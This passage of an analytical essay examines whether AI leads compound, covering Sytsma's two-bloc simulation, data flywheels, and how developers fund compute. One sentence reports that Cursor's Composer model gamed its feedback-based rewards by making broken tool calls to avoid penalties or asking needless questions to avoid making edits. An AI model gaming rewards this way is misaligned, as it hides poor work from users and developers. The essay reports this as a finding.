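A longer head start hardly changes how many leads fade, but it makes extreme gaps more common, partly because the head starts are large. With average values and fast investment, 24 months of outside advantage would make the leader about seven times as rich before any feedback.

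In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold. These leaders were on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. They meet the formal definition of a decisive economic advantage, which depends on the direction of the feedback, but a follower in that position would still be competitive.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx). Another 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only 2 on the loop between technology and deployment alone, because that loop usually runs into a shortage of hardware. In an essay on the results, Sytsma puts the median time to that gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years.

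### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make up 0.50 of that 0.80 range, so 62.5% of the runs are assigned self-reinforcing technology before the simulation starts. Roughly 78% of those 2,500 or so runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. If the range had stopped at 0.10, a quarter of the draws would have been positive, and the overall share of hundredfold gaps would probably have fallen from about half to less than a quarter.

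Sytsma calls the ranges speculative and says the results aren't forecasts. In his robustness checks, the results barely change when he counts fiftyfold gaps instead of hundredfold ones, or when he varies capital's share of income or the rate of depreciation. None of those checks tests the range of λx, which matters far more.

The lower end of that range has some historical basis in estimates of how quickly the value of research fades. The upper end comes from a chain of assumptions about automated AI research. Software progress currently doubles effective compute about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automation quadruples this rate for the leader alone, adding 4.2 a year. He also assumes that half of this progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speedup remains after diffusion, which gives 0.53, rounded down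 to 0.5.

Using this number as λx is a problem because it is the amount by which the log gap widens each year. That makes it a steady push, like φ, whereas λx multiplies the gap itself. The push from automation would also end once the follower had automated its own research. A positive λx requires the leader's speed advantage to keep growing with its lead, and an estimate of how much automation speeds up research doesn't establish that.

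There is even less evidence for the ranges of β and ρ. Sytsma says both parameters are entirely without empirical precedent and lets them vary from no effect to a dominant one. He also draws every parameter independently, although the real values may be related. For example, if AI research is easy to automate, it may also be easy to copy.

### What the follower can do

Sytsma reran the hundredfold cases with the follower taking countermeasures once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", represents tight controls on advanced chips and limits on the leader's supply chains and new infrastructure. At medium strength it cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The strong version makes these changes 1.5 times as large, and the weak version halves them. The other policy, "ecosystem containment", uses standards and purchasing rules to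 keep the leader's AI out of other countries.

| Policy | Hundredfold gap averted, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap averted, other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

"Averted" means only that the gap is below a hundredfold in year 20, so a case where the leader is 90 times as rich still counts as averted. Under strong denial, though, 85.5% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology end with a gap below fiftyfold. This suggests that "decisive" is too strong for many of these leads.

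Denial does badly against self-reinforcing technology largely because Sytsma assumes that it lowers λx only slightly. The weak, medium and strong versions lower λx by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Positive values run from 0 to 0.5, so these cuts would turn about 4%, 8% and 12% of them negative. The policies avert 3.0%, 6.2% and 11.5% of the cases, close to what we would expect from the cuts alone. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would produce very different results. The simulation can't show whether any real policy could do so, because that depends on how AI research works.

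Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the cases with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeds about 25% of the time if it starts early. It fits the other cases less well, because strong denial there works about equally well across a range of early starting points, while going from weak to strong denial triples the success rate.

A follower can deny the leader chips only if it controls something the leader needs. Most actual chip controls do the opposite, with the United States, the leader, restricting China's access. In the model, such restrictions would tend to widen the hardware gap.

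### Assumptions that shape the result

Constant parameters make extreme gaps easy to reach. If the log gap grows at 0.3 a year, a leader that is 100 times as rich as the follower will be about 500 times as rich a year later. But followers may learn faster when they have more to copy, which Sytsma acknowledges would turn some runaway leads into large but finite ones. The parameters could also change in the leader's favor. A negative λx might become positive once AI can do most AI research, so evidence that leads fade today doesn't show that they will fade then.

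The assumption that AI can replace any worker also matters. In an appendix, Sytsma allows for imperfect substitution. Suppose AI already supplies nine times as much labour as humans do. Under perfect substitution, 10% more AI labour raises total effective labour by about 9%. If the elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one kind of labour replaces the other) is 2, the increase is about 7.5%. Sytsma finds that this gap disappears as AI takes over more of the economy, but his formula gives that result only for elasticities above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same 10% adds only about 1%, and this effect shrinks as AI labour grows. If some essential tasks still need people, a lead in deployment may therefore add little to income.

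The model also leaves out alignment failures, misuse and loss of control. Its AI systems all do what their operators want, so caution is no safer than rushing. In reality, a leader that lost control of its systems would have no useful economic advantage, so Sytsma describes his results as conditional on solving these problems.

Finally, the follower can never overtake the leader in this model. If it caught up in technology while still behind in deployment, the leader's wider deployment would immediately reopen the technology gap. No term in the equations lets a follower's own strengths carry it past the leader, so we can use the model to distinguish fading leads from growing ones, but not to study leapfrogging.

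Other models of two rival countries give different results because they relax this assumption. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China. In the simulation, the United States keeps its lead as long as AI works as a tool alongside people. Once AI can produce things independently, the number of AI agents matters more, and China can narrow the gap and under some conditions overtake the United States, because it is good at scaling up.

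*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts the follower six months behind and lets diffusion close a fixed fraction of the gap each month. The race ends when either country reaches a final level of capability, so even a shrinking lead may be enough if it lasts until then. The paper explicitly assumes that the race ends at the first arrival rather than deriving this as a result.

Self-reinforcing progress also differs from a self-reinforcing lead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a scenario in which neither of two leading blocs could sustain accelerating progress alone, but the diffusion of advances between them takes the whole network past the threshold. Sytsma's equations contain only the differences between the blocs, so they can't show whether both are speeding up together.

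### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could split the world economy as the Industrial Revolution did, when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the others. A more radical possibility is that one country could come to produce nearly everything. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out the argument. After AGI, a country can turn output into more AI workers and robots, which produce more output. Its growth rate may then rise with its size:

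Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the country's starting output and k sets the strength of the feedback. An economy that starts 50% larger also starts growing 50% faster. At today's growth of about 3% a year, an economy 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead of it. If both follow the same accelerating path, the larger economy stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, or a 128-fold difference in output.

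Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much. Even if it does, countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world this way. Forethought thinks an AI leader could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a fast-growing leader might accept a temporary loss or threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

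The objection from trade has a deeper version. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, model countries that can keep accumulating capital without diminishing returns. These countries would grow at permanently different rates in isolation, but trade brings them all to the same long-run growth rate, even if no technology spreads between them.

Each country specialises in its own products, so a country that expands quickly has to cut its prices to sell more exports. If the price elasticity of demand for its exports is 2, selling twice as much means a price cut of about 29%, so revenue rises by only 41%. Lower prices reduce the return on further investment at home, while the country's growing demand for imports raises the return on investment abroad. Acemoglu and Ventura estimate that when a country grows one percentage point faster through accumulation, its export prices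 fall by about 0.6 percentage points relative to its import prices.

This is a serious challenge to Sytsma's model, in which both blocs make the same single good and these price effects can't arise. But the objection depends on specialisation. If AI lets the leader make for itself what it used to import, the follower loses its share in the leader's growth. Trade doesn't always favour convergence either. In *Trade, Growth, and Convergence in a Dynamic Heckscher-Ohlin Model*, Bajona and Kehoe (2006) find that countries which differ only in initial capital may converge or diverge, depending on how easily one traded good substitutes for another. In some cases the countries diverge with trade but would have converged without it.

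Forethought is more worried by diffusion. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and buyers could learn from what they bought. To stop this, a government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from an American-led alliance extending today's chip controls.

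### From countries to companies

A company would find it harder than a country to gain a decisive advantage. In Forethought's scenario, it would first need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion and a nine-month monopoly, it would have to double its capital every month, and governments would have strong reasons to step in. Forethought considers this unlikely but plausible. It also points out that a company is better than a country at refusing sales that would help its rivals.

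The narrower question of whether one AI developer can pull away from another needs only part of Sytsma's model. The loops from users to better models, from revenue to chips, and from AI to AI research all have counterparts inside a company, and the thresholds still compare those loops with how quickly rivals catch up. The simulated percentages don't apply to companies, because Sytsma chose several of the parameter ranges to describe whole economies. His range for μ, for instance, corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure.

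Some of the parameters could be quite different for companies. Customers can change AI suppliers far more easily than a country can rebuild its economy, so a better model may win business quickly and ρ may be high. That also means a leader can lose its customers quickly. Diffusion is probably faster too, at least between companies that hire from the same pool of researchers. A company that trails in revenue can still buy chips with investors' money, whereas a bloc in the model must rely on its own income. The hardware moat is therefore weaker between companies as long as investors will fund the one that is behind.

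## Data from users

When people use an AI model, they leave records of what they asked, which answers they accepted and where they gave up. In a loop called the data flywheel, training on those records makes the next model better, and the better model attracts more users. If the loop works this way, the company with the most users might keep improving faster than its rivals.

The argument needs four things to be true:

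1. Use produces data that rivals can't get.
2. The data improves the model at the tasks that decide who is ahead.
3. The improvement wins more use.
4. The loop outruns the ageing of the data and the spread of substitutes.

The economist Andrei Hagiu, who has modelled this kind of loop with Julian Wright, disagrees with the many executives who believe it gives them an unbeatable advantage. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t* quotes him as writing that "this thinking is usually wrong".

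### Whether rivals can get the same data

Pretraining relies mostly on web pages, books and code that any company can collect. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that this data gives no company an advantage, and that any advantage, if one exists, lies in private fine-tuning data and deployment records. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* concludes that data isn't currently a barrier, because developers can get it from open sources or buy it. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, objects to judging market power by the data a company already holds, and puts more weight on who controls the flow of future data. These views conflict less than they seem to, because old text can be available to everyone while companies keep new usage records private.

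Open data has mattered. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other training choices) and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

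The 2019 collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections came from much larger scrapes of the web and were better filtered, in some cases with a classifier that predicts which text will help a model. Developers didn't need customers to produce this data, and because it was public, any of them could benefit from it. The result also may not carry over to the frontier. Patel and Han point out that large models have enough capacity to benefit from text that would be wasted on a small one, so careful filtering may matter less for them. Better recipes also made very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured with small models.

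Usage records are harder to get, but a rival only needs equally useful records, which can come from different people. Someone who uses two chatbots supplies records to both companies. A developer without many users can pay people to do tasks and grade answers, or it can use distillation, which means training on the outputs of a model that has already learned from its own users. Rivals can therefore gain some of what a leader learned from its records even if the leader never shares them.

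### What the data adds

Search engines provide the most direct evidence, because they have long used clicks to decide which results to show. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data on past searches. Outside assessors then rated the quality of the results without knowing which engine had produced them. More data made the results substantially better for rare queries but hardly changed them for popular ones, where Cliqz was already about as good as Google. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, so having less data was a serious handicap.

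Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found a smaller effect at Microsoft's Bing. They followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing's records for a year and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. They used only the variation in clicks that came from Bing changing its top result, because people who search for a breaking story on the first day may differ from those who search later. Each doubling of the data raised the click rate by roughly half a percentage point. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They consider this part of their study more speculative than the rest because it needs strong assumptions.

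The two studies differ partly in scale. On American desktop computers, Google has about eight times Bing's share, which is only three doublings. A search engine with a hundredth of Google's data is almost seven doublings behind and has seen many rare queries only a few times, if ever. Klein and colleagues also describe a randomised trial in China, in which a smaller search engine lost access to the market leader's feed of search suggestions. Clicks on the smaller engine's suggestions fell by 4.6%.

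If AI models learn from users in a similar way, usage data should help newcomers a great deal and add less for a company that already has hundreds of millions of users. The analogy is loose, though, because a search engine can use a click to decide which page to show for that query, while a language model has to learn something from its users that also applies to other requests.

Coding tools are a closer test, because programmers accept or reject what the model writes. Cursor, which makes one, trains its Composer model on sessions with real users and can produce a new version every five hours. Its engineers find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates Cursor's account to March 2026, the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions and turns them into rewards, based for example on whether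 the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied reply. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions and deploys it again.

The reported gains are modest. According to daily.dev, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The model also learned to game the rewards, sometimes by producing broken tool calls to avoid a penalty or by asking needless questions instead of making an edit that the user might reject.

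Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, seems to have gained more. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and ZenML reports that training on users' reactions reduced the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. But 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, so if the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. Programmers will appreciate that, but it is weak evidence that the model can solve harder problems.

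A later Cursor model is better evidence for the flywheel. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents. Cursor built it on the openly available weights of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, so a company with plenty of usage data and no frontier model of its own came close to the frontier in coding. We can't attribute the whole result to usage data, because Cursor also trained the model extensively on simulated tasks. The example also shows that usage data may go to the company that makes the tool rather than the one that trained the underlying model.

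User feedback is probably least helpful for the hardest tasks. A programmer can usually tell whether an edit works, but few users can judge a new proof or a design for a chemical process. For such tasks, developers rely more on model-generated data that software has checked.

### Whether a better product wins more use

In a field experiment with 2,354 people, Allcott and colleagues tested how much search users care about quality. They paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and for part of this group a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. These users rated the results as worse, but Bing's share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points only. The standard error was 2.9, so the true effect could be anything from zero to about 9 points.

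When users respond weakly to quality and more data improves quality only slightly, a lead in users does little to reinforce itself. In the researchers' simulation, giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's market share unchanged at 88.9%.

AI customers may respond more to quality, especially businesses that pay by usage and test models on their own work. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, assume that a model 10% more capable than an equally priced rival has about 27% more customers. If that is roughly right, a better product gains far more use in AI than in search.

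A company can also win use by charging less. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price in every period, with the winner serving all customers. A product's value is s + f(N), where s is its worth without any data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has already sold, and f is what the firm has learned from its customers. In the simplest version, whichever firm wins the first period also wins all later ones. The winner is the firm with the higher value of

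s + (1 − δ)[f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …]

This is an average of the firm's present and future value if it keeps winning. The discount factor δ is below 1 and higher for more patient firms. The average matters because a firm can sell below cost now to get data that will improve its product later.

Suppose an incumbent has learned all it can, which adds 10 to its product's value. An entrant has no data, but each period of sales would add 2.5, up to 10. With δ at 0.95, the entrant's learning is worth 8.8 on average, so its product needs to be only 1.2 better in other respects to win, although it starts 10 behind on data. If it instead gains 3 per period, up to 12, its average is 10.6 and it wins with no other advantage. With δ at 0.9, the same entrant averages 9.3 and loses.

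A head start in data protects an incumbent much less when its rivals can afford to lose money for a while. Hagiu and Wright find that forcing the incumbent to share its data can weaken price competition, because an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to offer low prices to collect its own.

### When the loop compounds

Diminishing returns can stop the loop even if all its parts work. Suppose that each doubling of data adds one point of quality, and that each point of lead multiplies the leader's use relative to the follower's by 1.41. If the leader starts with four times as much data, it is two points ahead and gets about twice as much use. Old data loses its value, so by the next round the leader has only about twice as much useful data, and its lead falls to about one point.

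| Round | Leader's data relative to the follower's | Quality lead | Leader's use relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2 points | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1 point | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.5 points | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.25 points | 1.09 |

In every round the leader has more data, a better product and more users, but its quality lead still halves each time. The lead grows instead if customers are sensitive enough to quality. If each point of lead quadrupled relative use, the leader would have 16 times the follower's use after one round and 256 times after two. In this example, the loop compounds only if doubling a company's relative data more than doubles its relative use. If there is also a limit to how much data can improve the product, the quality lead eventually stops growing, however sensitive customers are.

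Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about competition, because their model has no such limit. Two firms take turns to invest in quality, and an improvement of size x costs

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is the firm's share of the market in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate and α measures how much user data helps. If α is 0.5, a firm with 80% of the market pays an extra 0.1 per unit of improvement, while one with 20% pays an extra 0.4. This advantage stays the same however good the products already are.

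In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, one firm takes over the market from almost any starting difference in quality, given enough time. Both firms then nearly stop innovating, because the loser knows that the winner could match any improvement more cheaply. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that a ceiling on quality would let the smaller firm catch up, and they find that sharing user data removes the cause of the takeover. Frontier AI has no obvious ceiling on quality. But the result also depends on user data continuing to make improvements cheaper, and the search evidence suggests that its contribution shrinks.

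Data also ages, as programming tools change and users bring new kinds of request. Zhang and Zhang describe a company's stock of useful data D with the equation

dD/dt = ηQ − μD

Here Q is the amount of use, η is how much useful data each unit of use yields, and μ is the rate at which data loses its value. If μ is 0.7 per year, data loses half its value in a year. A newcomer that attracted as much use as an established leader would have half the leader's stock of data after one year and three-quarters after two.

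Zhang and Zhang call the ratio η/μ the flywheel intensity. They simulated four companies, gave one of them 10% more data than the others, and varied the intensity from 0.5 to 2.5. When the intensity was below about 1.5, the advantage faded and the companies ended up with equal market shares, but above that level one company took the whole market.

We can't tell from this threshold which side of it the real industry is on. Zhang and Zhang set today's intensity at 1.2, but they justify this number only by saying that it lies below the threshold. Their formula for the threshold doesn't help either. It multiplies ηQ/μD by customers' sensitivity to capability and by the effect of data on capability, and predicts a takeover if the result exceeds a restoring force. When the stock of data is steady, ηQ equals μD, so the intensity cancels out. With the paper's values, the result is then about 1.6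 and the restoring force is 0.6, which would mean a takeover at any intensity. The figure of 1.5 therefore comes only from the simulation.

Substitutes for user data can end a company's data advantage faster than the ageing of its data does. Companies that made speech recognition software used to depend on data from their own customers. Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) reports that better AI and public data sets have since removed most of the value of learning from customers in some such applications. For language models, the obvious candidate for a substitute is model-generated data.

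### The largest audience and the best model

The number of users does not determine which company has the best model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, far more than Anthropic had, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the capability record in November.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the flywheel, in which the company with the most users pulls away, but weaker evidence against the value of usage data in general. If returns are logarithmic, ten times as many users amounts to just over three doublings of data, which a better training method could easily outweigh. The kind of use also matters. A long coding session in which a programmer corrects the model probably teaches it more than a thousand requests for recipes, so a company with fewer users may have more useful data.

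OpenAI might also have been further behind without its users. It set most of the records up to June 2026, and its large audience may have helped. But having more chips or better researchers could also explain those results, so we can't tell from the records alone whether users made a difference.

### Keeping customers without improving the model

Usage data can help a company keep customers even if the company can't apply what it learns elsewhere. Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users from learning within one user's account. Google Maps learns across users, because each driver's journey improves the traffic forecast for everyone. A smart thermostat learns within one account, by adapting to its household. A chatbot that remembers a user's projects and preferences does the same. The longer they use it, the more they lose by switching to a rival, but this memory doesn't improve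 the underlying model for anyone else.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, the same firm wins whether products learn across customers or within each account, but it earns less if the learning stays within accounts. A customer who spends a period with the rival then has a better alternative, because the rival has started to learn about them too, so the winner has to lower its price. If products learn in both ways, customers also have to guess which product others will choose. Each expects to become attached to the product they choose, so they prefer the one that others will help improve. An incumbent can then keep its customers simply because people expect it to, even if switching is free.

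Habit has a similar effect without any learning. Allcott and colleagues offered one group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing. Asked why they had stayed, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to, and 38% said they preferred Bing. Defaults also keep people from finding out what the alternative is like. The researchers estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if all users paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good each search engine was.

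For businesses, integration is probably a bigger obstacle to switching than habit. A firm may have connected a model to its documents and software, set its access permissions and trained staff to use it. To switch, the firm would have to repeat much of this work, so a rival's model has to be better by enough to justify the effort.

Lock-in can even weaken the flywheel. If customers don't switch, a company that builds a better model gains little extra use and therefore little extra data. Lock-in benefits the company that already has the customers, whether or not it has the best model, so in the gap equation it is a push like φ and doesn't make λ positive. It can still improve the next model indirectly, because a company that keeps its customers can spend their payments on chips.

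## Compute bought with revenue and outside capital

Revenue is a second way a leading developer's advantage might reinforce itself. A better model brings in more revenue, which buys more compute for training the next model, making it better too. The test is much the same as for user data. If a leader has twice its rival's compute, its advantage grows only if the resulting model lets it outspend the rival by more than two to one in the next round, and shrinks if the ratio is less than that.

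Outside capital complicates this loop because developers also buy chips with money from investors, lenders and parent companies. A company can therefore buy chips before it has a model that earns the revenue to pay for them.

### From a better model to more revenue

The developer with the best benchmark scores doesn't always earn the most. OpenAI set most of the records on the Epoch Capabilities Index up to June 2026, yet Anthropic overtook it in revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) compares the companies' run rates, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

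Demand grew fastest for coding and for agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and Anthropic's models were among the best at both. A developer that trails overall can therefore start the loop if it leads at something customers will pay for.

To pay for more compute, revenue also has to exceed costs. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites observers who said that in late 2024 the leading models were such close substitutes that prices barely covered the cost of running them. Margins have improved since then. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

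### Economies of scale

Research and training cost the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. Suppose two developers each spend $5 billion on research and training, and each spends 40% of its revenue on serving customers. A developer with $10 billion in revenue makes a $1 billion profit, while one with $2.5 billion loses $3.5 billion. Korinek and Vipra expect such economies of scale to push the market towards concentration.

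Serving has no such economy of scale. A tenfold increase in use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. In the example, the larger developer's total cost is 90 cents per dollar of revenue. Doubling its sales would cut that to 65 cents, but further growth could never bring it below 40 cents. Size helps most if the developer spends the savings on more research, which its smaller rival then has to match with less revenue.

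Serving customers also leaves fewer chips for research, because the same chips can be used for either. A leader with 100 units of compute that needs 60 to serve its customers has 40 left for research and training. A follower with 60 units and fewer customers may need only 20 to serve them, so it also has 40 left. Comparing the two companies' total compute would overstate the leader's advantage in developing the next model.

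In early 2026, Anthropic's capacity fell behind demand, and customers met usage limits and outages. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much they will need. Buying too much reduces their margins, while buying too little drives customers away. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that the outages pushed some of Anthropic's business clients to competitors. When chips are short, a developer with a better model can therefore lose revenue to rivals.

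### Who pays for the next chips

In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs, including research. Compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic took in about $1.70 in revenue for each dollar it spent on them, down from a little over $2 in the previous quarter.

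The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Such contracts can run for as long as 20 years. Even if Anthropic spread the payments evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $68 billion. Revenue from customers covers nearly all of Anthropic's current spending, but the planned expansion depends on future growth.

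Investors were already betting on that growth when Anthropic was much smaller. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt funding a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of the debt pays for Google's AI chips, which a specially created company buys and leases to Anthropic, and about $15 billion pays for data centres.

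Two suppliers reduced the lenders' risk. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips go into use, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest tranche, $24 billion with Broadcom's backing, and 8.5% on $4.5 billion without it. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost $660 million more a year in interest. The guarantee accounts for only part of that difference, because the lenders with Broadcom's backing are also first in line for repayment.

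Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. An article in The Information, based on a panel of executives from three companies that rent out chips, calls capital the main bottleneck. Both could be right, because chip-rental companies have to raise large sums themselves, and lenders may ask much more of a developer without a rich supplier behind it.

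Whether outside capital reinforces a lead depends on how investors divide it. Suppose a leader can spend 60 from its own revenue, a follower can spend 20, and investors have another 80 to invest.

| How investors divide the 80 | Leader's budget | Follower's budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 100 | 60 | 1.7 |
| In proportion to revenue | 120 | 40 | 3 |
| All to the leader | 140 | 20 | 7 |

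A lead can compound before the leader makes any profit if investors back only the likely winner, but they have also backed companies that were behind. Anthropic's bill for cloud computing was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was about four-fifths of that average.

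A follower with a rich parent company doesn't have to persuade lenders. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's best guess is that slightly under half of Google's share went to Google DeepMind, which would be about as much as OpenAI had. Google can pay for its chips with advertising and cloud revenue even if its AI models earn less than their rivals. A government could also fund a follower, and might tolerate losses for longer because it may want the technology for military or political reasons.

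But money alone doesn't keep a developer at the front. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place in a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anybody willing to spend enough could enter. In 2026 xAI, a follower, agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, which had more paying customers. The deal covered a whole data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year in total.

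Anthropic's dependence on its rivals weakens the loop in another way. It rents most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in it, buy its models and sell AI of their own. Part of what Anthropic earns from a better model therefore goes to companies that can spend it on competing models. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first and learn about its plans. Anthropic has begun leasing data centres more directly, which should reduce this dependence, but the leases add about $125 billion in rent over five years to its fixed commitments, which it would still owe if customers left for a better model.

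### How much compute explains

Chips reinforce a lead only if they make the next model better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

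For a score p, corrected for guessing, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" in the paper's title, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

The period effect for the latest models is 0.69, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score (10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5). All of this gain had arrived by the middle of 2024, and the estimate for the final period is slightly lower than the estimate for the period before it.

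The developer effects imply efficiency differences of up to 61-fold, but that is the gap between Nvidia, whose models in the data are small, and a pool of minor developers. By the same measure, OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as the minor developers, Anthropic 9 times and Google 6 times. These three differ from one another by less than twofold, and the margins of error are far wider. Individual models vary more. Within the main developers, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th to perform equally well.

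Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They break down the improvement from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. When they repeat the analysis without the proprietary models whose compute figures they had to take from an outside website, LifeArchitect.ai, DeepSeek V3 becomes the best model of the last period.

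| Source of improvement, in log-odds | Up to GPT-4.5 | Up to DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |

Compute is the largest contributor in both columns, though much less so in the second. The second column is only a rough check, because its parts add up to 1.2 while the two models' scores differ by about 1.8.

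### Anthropic's case for algorithms

Kaplan uses Anthropic's own records to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He says Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high.

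Running at 40% of peak speed, about 29,000 H100 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The statement covers most models, not all, so the strongest may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from outside, points this out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He also roughly halves his estimate for several of Anthropic's Opus models.

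Overestimates like these would bias the study by Mertens and colleagues in different ways, depending on their pattern:

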